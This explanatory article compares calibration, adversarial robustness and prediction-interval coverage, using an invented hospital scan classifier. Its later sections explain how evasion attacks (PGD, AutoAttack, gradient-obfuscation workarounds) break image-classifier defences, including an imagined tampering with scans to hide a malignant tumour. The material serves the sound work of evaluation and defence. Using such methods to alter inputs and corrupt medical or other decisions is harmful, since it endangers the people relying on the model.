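# Calibration, Adversarial Robustness and Interval Coverage as Separate Measures of a Model's Reliability

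## What do calibration, robustness and coverage each promise?

Calibration, adversarial robustness and interval coverage each affect how far people can rely on a predictive model's output. Calibration measures how closely the probabilities a model attaches to its answers match how often those answers are correct. Adversarial robustness measures whether the answers hold when somebody tampers with the input. Some models report a range or list instead of a single answer, and coverage measures how often it contains the truth. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others.

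People often use the word "reliability" for calibration, robustness and coverage alike. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, uses a definition from an international standard, under which a reliable item does what its users require without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. This definition does not specify what the user requires or which conditions apply. A hospital that wants trustworthy probabilities and a hospital that fears tampering could both ask a supplier for a reliable model, but they would need different tests.

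### A hospital model

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) makes the usual distinction between two common kinds of predictive model. Classifiers predict one of a fixed list of labels, while regression models predict a value on a continuous scale. Both learn from examples that people have already paired with the right answer.

An invented hospital's radiology department uses one model of each kind, packaged as a single product. Every scan shows one lesion, a patch of abnormal tissue. The classifier labels it a cyst, a benign tumour or a malignant tumour, and the regression model predicts its diameter in millimetres. To test the product, the hospital runs it on a test set of 1,000 scans that were not used to build it, and follows up every patient until it knows the true diagnosis and the true size. If the hospital kept only the lesions that surgeons chose to remove, the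 test set would contain too many suspicious cases, whereas NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

For each scan, the classifier computes a probability for every label, say 80% for malignant, 15% for benign and 5% for cyst. Its answer is the label with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 80%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence as the probability that the answer is correct, which is how a doctor would want to read the number. But the way a classifier computes its confidence doesn't guarantee that it matches this probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) treats such raw probabilities as a rule of thumb that may be untrustworthy.

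A model can also report several possibilities at once. For a doubtful scan, the classifier might return a prediction set, "benign or malignant tumour", and the regression model might return a prediction interval, 14 to 20 mm. A larger set or a wider interval indicates more uncertainty. The nominal level is the share of cases in which the method is supposed to capture the truth, such as 90%. A prediction interval differs from the confidence interval familiar from opinion polls, which is about a fixed feature of a population, such as the average diameter across all patients. The prediction interval is about the lesion in the next scan, and it is usually much wider because single lesions vary far more than averages do.

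### The promises, one at a time

For this hospital's model, calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Robustness means that small adversarial changes to the scan don't change the model's answer. Coverage means that its 90% intervals contain the true diameter 90% of the time.

Suppose the classifier gives a confidence of 80% on 200 of the 1,000 scans. If it is calibrated at that level, about 160 of those 200 answers are correct. Guo and colleagues require the match at every level of confidence, so a good match at 80% does not make up for a poor one at 99%. They add that no real model achieves this perfectly, so calibration is judged by the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. In their example of automated health care, control should pass to a human doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. If the hospital sends every scan below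 70% confidence to a second radiologist and the model is overconfident, some of the scans that most need a second reading will not get one.

A slightly different definition is common in statistics. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define calibration for a yes-or-no outcome to mean that among all cases to which the model gives a 20% probability of "yes", about 20% should turn out to be "yes". This probability is for a fixed event, such as malignancy, rather than for the model's top-ranked label. With three labels, a classifier's top-ranked labels may be right exactly as often as its confidence implies, while the probability it gives to malignancy is too low on the scans where malignancy ranks second. They also point out that calibration does not require much knowledge. If 30% of all lesions are malignant, a model that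 outputs "30% malignant" for every scan is perfectly calibrated on that question but is no help in deciding whom to treat first.

Robustness, the second promise, matters because image classifiers can fail in ways that human readers do not expect. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but cause a network to misclassify an image it had classified correctly. NIST calls this an evasion attack and the altered input an adversarial example. In the hospital, someone with access to the image files might shift the brightness of each pixel by an amount no radiologist could see, causing the classifier to label a malignant tumour a cyst.

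A promise of robustness to small, hostile changes has no content until a threat model sets limits on "small" and "hostile". Mądry and colleagues attach to each input a set of allowed changes, chosen for images so that the altered picture still looks the same. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) also includes what the attacker knows in the threat model. In NIST's classification, that can range from complete knowledge of the system to only what the attacker can learn by sending it inputs and looking at the results. The promise applies to every change within the stated limits, but to no others. A model that withstands invisible changes in brightness may still fail when somebody rotates the scan or pastes in part of another patient's image.

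Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. The regression model issues 1,000 intervals at a nominal level of 90%, so about 900 of them should contain the diameter that the hospital later establishes. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the aim as at least 90%, so coverage above 90% also meets it. An interval of 14 to 20 mm succeeds if the lesion measures 17 mm. It fails equally if the lesion measures 20.5 mm or 45 mm, because coverage takes no account of the size of a miss.

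Coverage also doesn't measure how wide an interval is. An interval of 0 to 500 mm would contain the diameter of every lesion the department will ever see, but it would be useless to a surgeon. This matters in practice because conformal prediction can turn any model's scores into sets or intervals with guaranteed coverage, provided new cases resemble the held-out ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that when the underlying model is poor, the guarantee still holds but the sets become large, or in the extreme case infinite. The hospital therefore has to check how wide the intervals are as well as how often they contain the true value.

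### What each promise is about, and how it counts

Calibration concerns the model's stated probability, robustness its chosen label, and coverage its reported set. An engineer can change one of these outputs without changing the others. For example, lowering all of the classifier's confidences by the right amount could improve its calibration without changing any diagnosis. Extending every diameter interval by 2 mm at each end would raise coverage or leave it unchanged, and would not affect the diagnoses or their probabilities.

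The measures also count errors differently. Calibration is an average taken separately at each level of confidence, so a calibrated model should get about 40 of the 200 answers it gives at 80% confidence wrong. If all 200 were right, the model would be miscalibrated because its confidence was too low. Coverage also allows for errors. At 90% coverage, about 100 of the 1,000 intervals may miss the true value.

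Robustness allows no such quota for the scan in question. Even a modest scan has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and there are too many ways to alter them within the permitted limits to count. If the model mislabels a single one of those altered scans, it is not robust on that scan, however many of the others it labels correctly. The standard is this strict because an attacker can search for a flaw that random noise would almost never hit. A thousand trials with random noise are therefore weak evidence of robustness. Evaluators do report an average, the share of test scans on which the model stays correct, but a scan counts towards that share only if the model would label every permitted alteration of it correctly.

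The two ways of counting require different evidence. The hospital can estimate how often something happens by counting outcomes on its test set. To assess the worst case, it needs either a search through the permitted changes, which may miss one that makes the model fail, or a mathematical proof that no such change exists.

Averages do not show where the failures fall. Suppose 900 of the hospital's lesions are under 30 mm and 100 are larger. The intervals might contain the true diameter for 880 of the small lesions and only 20 of the large ones. That makes the promised 900 out of 1,000, but the intervals for large lesions are wrong four times out of five. Angelopoulos and Bates call this coverage marginal, meaning averaged over cases.

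Calibration is somewhat stricter because it has to hold at each level of confidence, but the same thing can happen within a level. The 200 scans at 80% could come from two scanners, with the model correct on 95 of 100 scans from one and 65 of 100 from the other. That makes 160 correct out of 200, so the model looks perfectly calibrated at that level unless someone separates the results by scanner.

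### From the tested scans to the next one

The hospital wants to know about the scan after the 1,000th, and that requires an assumption. The usual one is exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues informally define a sequence of cases as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Suppose the hospital draws 1,500 scans at random from last year's archive. It holds out 500 to decide how wide the intervals must be and treats the other 1,000 as new patients. Shuffling all 1,500 and splitting them again would not change any probabilities. A "new" scan is therefore no more likely to be unusually hard than a held-out scan, and the errors on the 500 are a fair guide to the errors on the rest.

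Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. Random draws without replacement from a finite archive of scans are also exchangeable, even though they are dependent because each draw changes what remains.

When the assumption fails, the usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it meets in use. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of an upgrade to a new X-ray machine whose images have a different format or look. They also describe feedback loops, in which a model's output changes the data it later receives, as when film recommendations gradually alter what viewers like. A hospital could create such a loop by accident if doctors came to trust the model on easy lesions and ordered further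 scans only for the doubtful ones. Later scans would then be harder than earlier ones.

The new scans are no longer interchangeable with the held-out ones, even though nobody picked them to defeat the model, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. Calibration has the same limitation. The textbook defines it relative to one distribution of cases, and Guo and colleagues assume that the scans used for training, adjusting and testing all come from the same one. A claim that the model is right 80% of the time when it assigns 80% confidence therefore applies to a certain population of patients and a certain set of machines. Robustness is a little different. For any given scan, it extends to altered versions within the threat model, even if they resemble nothing in the archive. But the share of scans on which the model is robust still describes only the scans that the hospital happened to test.

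### Two words with more than one use

"Robustness" here means resistance to deliberate changes, unless the text specifies natural shift. Many official documents use the word differently. Owotogbe and colleagues divide robustness into adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, and non-adversarial robustness, which concerns things like noise, blur, worn sensors and distribution shift. NIST's framework defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, and lists adversarial examples under security. The EU's AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the paragraph that mentions robustness, and adversarial examples in the next paragraph, under cybersecurity.

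Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act's "robustness" corresponds to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness. They also find that the Act uses the term inconsistently, since one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) uses "technical robustness" for resistance to attempts to alter a system's use. A supplier who calls the scan model robust may therefore have tested it on blurred images and three brands of scanner without testing it against deliberate attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to the rest.

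"Calibration" can also confuse readers because it has two uses. As a property of a model, it is the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. Papers on conformal prediction also speak of a "calibration set" and a "calibration step". Angelopoulos and Bates use these terms for a held-out set of fresh labelled cases, about 500 in their example, and for the step that uses them to decide how large the prediction sets must be. The same data can also be used to correct a model's probabilities, and Angelopoulos and colleagues use "calibration set" for both purposes. If the supplier reports having calibrated the product on 500 of the hospital's scans, the hospital should ask which of the two it did. Setting the width of the diameter intervals doesn't change the classifier's confidences, so an 80% confidence that was too high will still be too high.

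## How is calibration error measured, and how can the figure mislead?

Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as a formula, which must hold for every confidence p between 0 and 1:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

The left-hand side is the probability that an answer is correct, given that the model's confidence in it is p. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between the two sides over all the model's answers. If the ECE is 0.05, confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average. The ECE does not measure the direction of the gap, so a model with an ECE of 0.05 may be overconfident, underconfident or a mixture of both.

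The hospital can't compute this average directly from its 1,000 scans. Confidence is a continuous number, so the test set might contain one scan at 0.8013, another at 0.8027 and none at exactly 0.80. One scan at each confidence is far too little to estimate an accuracy. The usual way round this is to group scans with similar confidences into bins, find the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

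ECE ≈ sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose the hospital uses two bins. The upper bin holds 600 scans, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90. The lower bin holds 400 scans, with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.75. The gap is 0.05 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.05. If the hospital puts all 1,000 scans in a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.85, the accuracy is 0.84 and the ECE is only 0.01. The ECE falls because the model is overconfident on the high-confidence scans and underconfident on the others, and these opposite errors nearly cancel in a single bin.

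The same thing can happen inside any bin, however narrow. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error never exceeds the true one. They also construct cases in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a practical test, they adjusted an image classifier's confidences with a standard method and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins.

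### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Adding bins can make the ECE less accurate, because each bin then holds fewer cases. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten scans in a bin, all at a confidence of 0.5, it should be right on five of them on average. But as with heads in ten coin tosses, it will get exactly five only about a quarter of the time. The average gap between accuracy and confidence in such a bin is about 0.12, even though the true gap is zero. With 100 scans the average gap falls to 0.04, and with 1,000 to about 0.013. These chance gaps don't cancel across bins, because the ECE counts a gap in either direction as positive, so a perfectly calibrated model will almost always have a measured ECE above zero.

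Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate this bias for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a calibrated model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the binned estimate averages about K/(6n) with K bins and n cases. With 15 bins and 1,000 cases that is 0.0025, equivalent to a typical gap of 0.05. A hospital that found a gap of that size with 15 bins might be seeing only noise. The two-bin result above is more reliable, since the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.012 for the 600 scans and 0.022 for the 400.

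*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) tested estimates of calibration error on simulated models whose true error was known. The estimates were most biased for perfectly calibrated models. In one set of simulations, reliably detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% could be reliably detected. A small test set therefore cannot reliably show whether a model is moderately miscalibrated.

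### Choosing the bins

Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, which Roelofs and colleagues describe as the most popular choice. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal steps. Neural networks often give most of their answers with very high confidence, so the top bin may hold nearly all the cases while the lower bins hold so few that their estimates are mostly noise. Equal-count bins put the same number of cases in each bin, so they are narrow where cases are dense and wide where they are sparse. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count bins consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error.

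The bias can also lead engineers to choose the wrong correction. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods of adjusting confidence on each of ten image classifiers, using smooth curves fitted to the data as the reference for which method worked best. Selecting a method by standard binned ECE gave the same result as the reference for only three classifiers, compared with seven for an alternative measure. The alternative uses bins with equal numbers of predictions and adds bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next, on the reasoning that a sensible model should not become less accurate as it becomes more confident.

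Chatterjee and Barber mention another rule, which sets the number of bins at roughly the cube root of the number of cases and would give the hospital ten bins. Kängsepp and colleagues (2025), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, propose choosing the number by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on one part of the data and checking on another. No fixed rule suits every model. When Chatterjee and Barber tested four classifiers that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative, ten bins worked well for two of them and poorly for the other two.

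Chatterjee and Barber adapt a proof that no estimator of ECE, whatever bins it uses, can be accurate for every possible model and population, however large the sample. The true accuracy could vary between nearby confidence levels too finely to be detected with any test set. Any usable estimate therefore relies on the assumption that accuracy changes fairly gradually as confidence rises. This is plausible for most real classifiers, but the hospital cannot verify it from its scans.

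### Newer estimators

Chatterjee and Barber's own estimator uses no bins and has nothing to tune. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a lesion is malignant. They sort the cases by predicted probability and compute each case's error, which is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus the probability. They multiply each error by the next case's error and average the products. If the model is calibrated, the chance errors of neighbouring cases are unrelated and the products average out to zero. If the model's probabilities are too high in some range, neighbouring errors there both tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error. In simulations and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, the estimator tracked the reference value more closely than the binned estimates did.

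In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) treat a model as miscalibrated to the extent that somebody could improve its probabilities without looking at the inputs again. They fit a correction to the model's probabilities on four fifths of the test data, measure how much it helps on the remaining fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every fifth. Because they never judge a correction on the cases used to fit it, noise does not inflate the estimate of calibration error. A poor correction only makes the estimate too low.

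To check this, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 344 real classifiers and drew new labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true error. For classifiers with two labels, most of the estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. But for the ordinary two-label ECE, 15 equal-count bins were statistically tied with the standard version of V-ECE on test sets of about 900 to 10,000 cases. V-ECE had a clearer advantage for classifiers with three or more labels, where it was the most accurate of the five estimators tested. Even there, its estimate was typically only about 72% of the true error, and about 30% when the gaps were squared, so a hospital that used it should treat the result as a likely minimum.

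### When a tiny change makes the ECE jump

A tiny change in a model's predictions can cause a large jump in ECE, and better estimators cannot fix this because it follows from the definition. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example, adapted here to the hospital. Suppose half of all lesions are malignant and the model gives every scan a 50% probability of malignancy. It is perfectly calibrated. After a software update, it gives 50.1% to every malignant lesion and 49.9% to every other lesion. All the lesions at 50.1% are now malignant and none of those at 49.9% are, so the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. The binned estimate after the update also depends on the number of equal-width bins. It is 0.499 if the number is even, because a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups, but 0 if the number is odd, because both groups share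 the middle bin.

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the distance from calibration instead, which is the smallest average change to the model's probabilities that would make it perfectly calibrated. After the update, moving every probability back to 50% requires a change of 0.001, so the distance is at most 0.001. The distance is hard to compute in general, but smooth calibration error approximates it.

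Smooth calibration error multiplies each case's error (outcome minus probability) by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on the stated probability, then averages the results. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows that the ECE is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce. In the example, a weight of −1 at 49.9% and +1 at 50.1% produces the full 0.499. Smooth calibration error is the largest average possible when the weight can change by no more than the probability does. Between probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501, the weight can therefore change by at most 0.002, which limits the average to about 0.0005.

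Smooth calibration error only loosely approximates the distance from calibration. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 is compatible with a distance anywhere from about 0.01 to its square root, 0.1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure computed only from predicted probabilities and outcomes can avoid this quadratic gap.

The jump is also partly justified. After the update, a doctor who knew what 50.1% really meant could diagnose every lesion correctly, while a doctor who took it at face value would treat it as a coin toss. Gopalan and Hu show that the ECE limits this kind of loss. If the payoff from each decision lies between 0 and 1, taking the model's probabilities at face value lowers the expected payoff by at most twice the ECE, compared with the best possible use of them. A small ECE is therefore reassuring about decisions based on the probabilities, whereas a small distance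 from calibration is reassuring about the probabilities themselves.

### The top answer, each label or all of them together

The hospital's figure of 0.05 refers to the confidence in the model's top answer. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counts 82 major metrics and distinguishes three meanings of calibration for models with more than two labels. Top-answer calibration, the most common, covers only the label with the highest probability, class-wise calibration covers the probability of each label separately, and full calibration covers the whole list of probabilities at once.

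A top-answer ECE can miss dangerous errors in a model's other probabilities. Suppose the model gives each of 100 scans a 60% probability of benign tumour, 30% of cyst and 10% of malignant tumour. Follow-up finds 60 benign tumours, 10 cysts and 30 malignant tumours. The top answer is right 60% of the time, as stated, so these scans add nothing to the top-answer ECE. Yet malignancy is three times as common as the model's probability implies. Kumar and colleagues use a similar medical example, with a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, to argue for checking every label. A hospital that bases decisions on the probability of malignancy needs at least the class-wise check for that label.

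Full calibration is stricter still. A model might give two equal-sized groups of scans the same 10% probability of malignancy but different probabilities for the other two labels. If the true rate of malignancy is 5% in one group and 15% in the other, the 10% is correct on average and passes the class-wise check. Full calibration would require the 10% to be correct within each group. Full calibration is also much harder to measure, because the number of possible lists of probabilities grows rapidly with the number of labels, so most bins would be empty. *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (Gruber and Bach, 2025) offers a way to compare and tune estimators of full calibration, and V-ECE can estimate it without bins.

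### Temperature scaling

If the hospital finds its model miscalibrated, the standard first remedy is temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues introduced it after finding that the large networks of the time were often overconfident. They suggest that training was partly responsible. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, training continues to improve its score by raising its confidence in those answers. Lane cites later work in which newer designs were among the best calibrated, so overconfidence is not a fixed feature of neural networks.

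A classifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a single number, the temperature, before this conversion. If the model's probabilities are 80% malignant, 15% benign and 5% cyst, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 59%, 26% and 15%. A temperature above 1 always lowers the confidence and one below 1 always raises it. The order of the labels stays the same, so the diagnoses and the accuracy don't change.

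To find T, an engineer runs the unchanged network on a held-out set and picks the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the true label, and it is high when the model gives true labels very low probabilities. The search takes a fraction of a second. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 labels, Guo and colleagues report that temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. On a set of Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already 0.85%, it rose slightly to 0.91%.

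A single temperature can correct only a general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. The hospital's model is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.70. A temperature above 1 would bring the 0.95 down towards the true 0.90, but it would also push the 0.70 further below the true 0.75. A temperature below 1 would do the reverse. To correct both errors, the hospital would need a more flexible method, which requires more held-out data. Guo and colleagues found that a method that fits thousands of numbers made calibration worse on data sets with many labels, because the held-out set was too small.

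### Calibrated and useless

A model can also become calibrated in a much cruder way, by assigning every scan the same probabilities. If 30% of all lesions are malignant, a model that assigns every scan a 30% probability of malignancy has an ECE of exactly zero. Stricter definitions of calibration don't rule this out, because the model is fully calibrated if it also assigns every scan the overall rates of benign tumours and cysts.

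Calibrated probabilities can still lack information that would improve decisions. Gopalan and Hu's work on decisions shows that acting on calibrated probabilities at face value is the best anyone can do with those probabilities alone. Suppose a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of malignancy exceeds 10%. The model that always states 30% would send all 1,000 patients for a biopsy, which is the right policy for a doctor who knows nothing else about them. A model that could tell malignant lesions from benign ones would spare the 700 patients whose lesions are benign.

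The Brier score does register this difference. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the average of (probability − outcome)², with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The model that always states 30% scores 0.21, and a model that identified every malignant lesion with certainty would score 0. It needs no bins, because each case contributes its own squared error. The score is the sum of two parts:

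Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

Here p is the stated probability and c is how often the event happens when the model states p. The left-hand term is the squared calibration error. The right-hand term, called refinement, is small when the model sorts cases into groups whose outcomes are nearly certain, and large when each group contains a mix of outcomes. For the model that always states 30%, the calibration term is 0 and the refinement term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

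The Brier score splits the same way for confidence if the "event" is that the top answer is correct. Suppose the hospital's 600 scans all have a confidence of exactly 0.95 and its 400 scans 0.70. Each confidence is 0.05 away from its group's accuracy, so the calibration part is 0.05² = 0.0025. The refinement part is 0.129, for a total of 0.1315. Replacing every confidence with 0.84, the model's overall accuracy, reduces the calibration part to 0 but raises the refinement part, and therefore the total, to 0.1344. The miscalibrated confidences have the lower (better) Brier score because they still separate answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely.

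The Brier score can't replace a measure of calibration because it also depends on how difficult the cases are. A perfectly calibrated model with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy on every case scores 0.21. An underconfident model that states 90% and is right 99% of the time gets a better (lower) score of 0.018. Whatever the calibration, easy cases improve the score and ambiguous ones worsen it. Separating calibration error from the rest of the score requires an estimate of the model's actual accuracy at each confidence level, which involves the same difficulties as binning.

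### A trivial method with a record score

Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy may sound like a trick that nobody would fall for. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested it against serious methods. They took a widely downloaded image classifier and split 50,000 ImageNet images into 10,000 for fitting and 40,000 for testing. Their trivial method measures the classifier's accuracy on the 10,000 images and states that figure as the confidence for every later image. The results, all multiplied by 100, were:

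| Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14 | 9.42 | 22.73 | 65.35 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 21.95 | 56.83 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.14 | 0.18 | 27.51 | 144.66 |

The trivial method looks far better than temperature scaling if we consider only ECE and accuracy. A smoothed version of ECE, which avoids hard-edged bins, also came out at 0.18. But the other two columns show that the Brier score is worse than before any adjustment and the negative log-likelihood has more than doubled. Most of that increase comes from the images the classifier gets wrong, because the trivial method divides the remaining 15% of probability equally among the 999 other labels, leaving the true label with almost none.

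Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential papers report only accuracy and ECE or similar measures, or put all other metrics in an appendix. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they recommend that anyone proposing a new calibration method also report the Brier score or the negative log-likelihood. If the hospital's supplier used the trivial method, its model would give 84% confidence on every scan and have an ECE close to zero. No scan would fall below the 70% threshold, so none would go to the second radiologist.

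## How is adversarial accuracy measured, and what does the figure leave out?

Calibration error describes how a model behaves on the test scans as they are. To measure adversarial accuracy, the hospital has to alter the scans, and it must first decide which alterations count. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define the threat model for an input x as the set of all valid inputs z that satisfy:

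distance between x and z ≤ ε

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the attacker can change an image, and its meaning depends on how the hospital measures distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. In an image with 256 levels of brightness, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 limit of 1 lets the attacker change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

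The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including the numbers it learned in training. The hospital's real attacker may know much less, but a model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a less informed one with the same budget.

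Once the hospital has fixed a threat model, its model's true robustness is the share of test scans that the model labels correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Evaluators instead attack the model and measure the share of test scans it still labels correctly, which is called the adversarial accuracy.

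### How an attack searches

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original scan, or from a random point within the budget, and computes the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. It then computes the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest, and moves the scan a small step in that direction. If the scan is now outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the nearest allowed point. With a budget of eight levels, for example, a pixel that started at 120 and reached 131 goes back to 128. The attack repeats this process, often 100 or more times, and succeeds if the model gives the final scan a wrong label.

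PGD can fail to find a damaging change that exists. Croce and Hein trace some failures to the step size, which strongly affects the result and has to be chosen in advance. They trace others to the usual loss function. When a model's confidence is extremely close to 100%, the gradient of the loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. They found this in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. An attack that used the standard loss left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, while a set of four attacks left only 40.22%. The model had looked robust largely because of its extreme confidence, and PGD became far more effective when the model's raw scores were divided by a constant, as in temperature scaling.

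Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the standard loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches by trial and error without using gradients. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, and an input counts as safe only if all four fail.

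Suppose the hospital adopts an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a white-box attacker. The classifier reads 840 of the 1,000 scans correctly before any attack, and the other 160 count as failures. One attack makes it misread 400 of the 840. A second makes it misread 140 of the remaining 440, which leaves 300, so the adversarial accuracy is 30%. If the second attack had run alone on all 840, it might have caused 350 misreadings, including 210 on scans where the first attack also succeeded. Each attack alone would therefore have given a figure of 44% or 49%, respectively. Both are too high, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each scan.

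In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the four attacks in AutoAttack and 0% under all four together. The paper that introduced the model had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack. Across 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

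### An upper bound that keeps falling

The hospital's 30% is an upper bound on the model's true robustness on these scans. A third attack could make the model misclassify some of the 300 scans that it still classified correctly under the first two, but it can't reverse the failures already found. With 1,000 scans, the standard error of the 30% is about 1.4 points. A larger test set would reduce the standard error, but it wouldn't correct the overestimate that results from a weak attack.

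*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how loose the upper bound can be. It examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were presented as secure against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that do not guide an attack to damaging changes, even though those changes still exist. Some of these defences processed the image in a way that has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient differed on every run, or used such long chains of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

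Athalye and colleagues found a way around each trick. If a defence cleans up the image before classifying it, the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so their attack can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. It still runs the full defence to get the model's answer. The gradient is slightly wrong, but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps. If a defence uses randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many runs. If it uses a long chain of computations, the attack searches over a different set of variables whose gradients don't vanish or explode. They broke one of the seven defences partially and the other six completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when those six were used on their own.

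They also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. Another is that an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image still fails on some images, even though it could replace the whole picture. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not catch every case, so their absence does not prove that a defence is sound. Other researchers had begun to treat it as proof.

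The safer check is an adaptive evaluation, in which someone who has studied the defence designs an attack against it. For example, the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines results from randomly altered copies of an image at several resolutions. Its developers reported adversarial accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports an adaptive attack that reduced these figures to 11% and 14%, and again attributes the original overestimate to masked gradients.

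*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some of this attack's changes reached 160/255, twenty times the agreed budget, and that the defence is significantly more robust than the attack suggested. The note still found some vulnerability when the attack stayed within the budget, so the disagreement is about how far such an attack lowers the 72%. An adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on robustness only if every successful attack stayed within the threat model.

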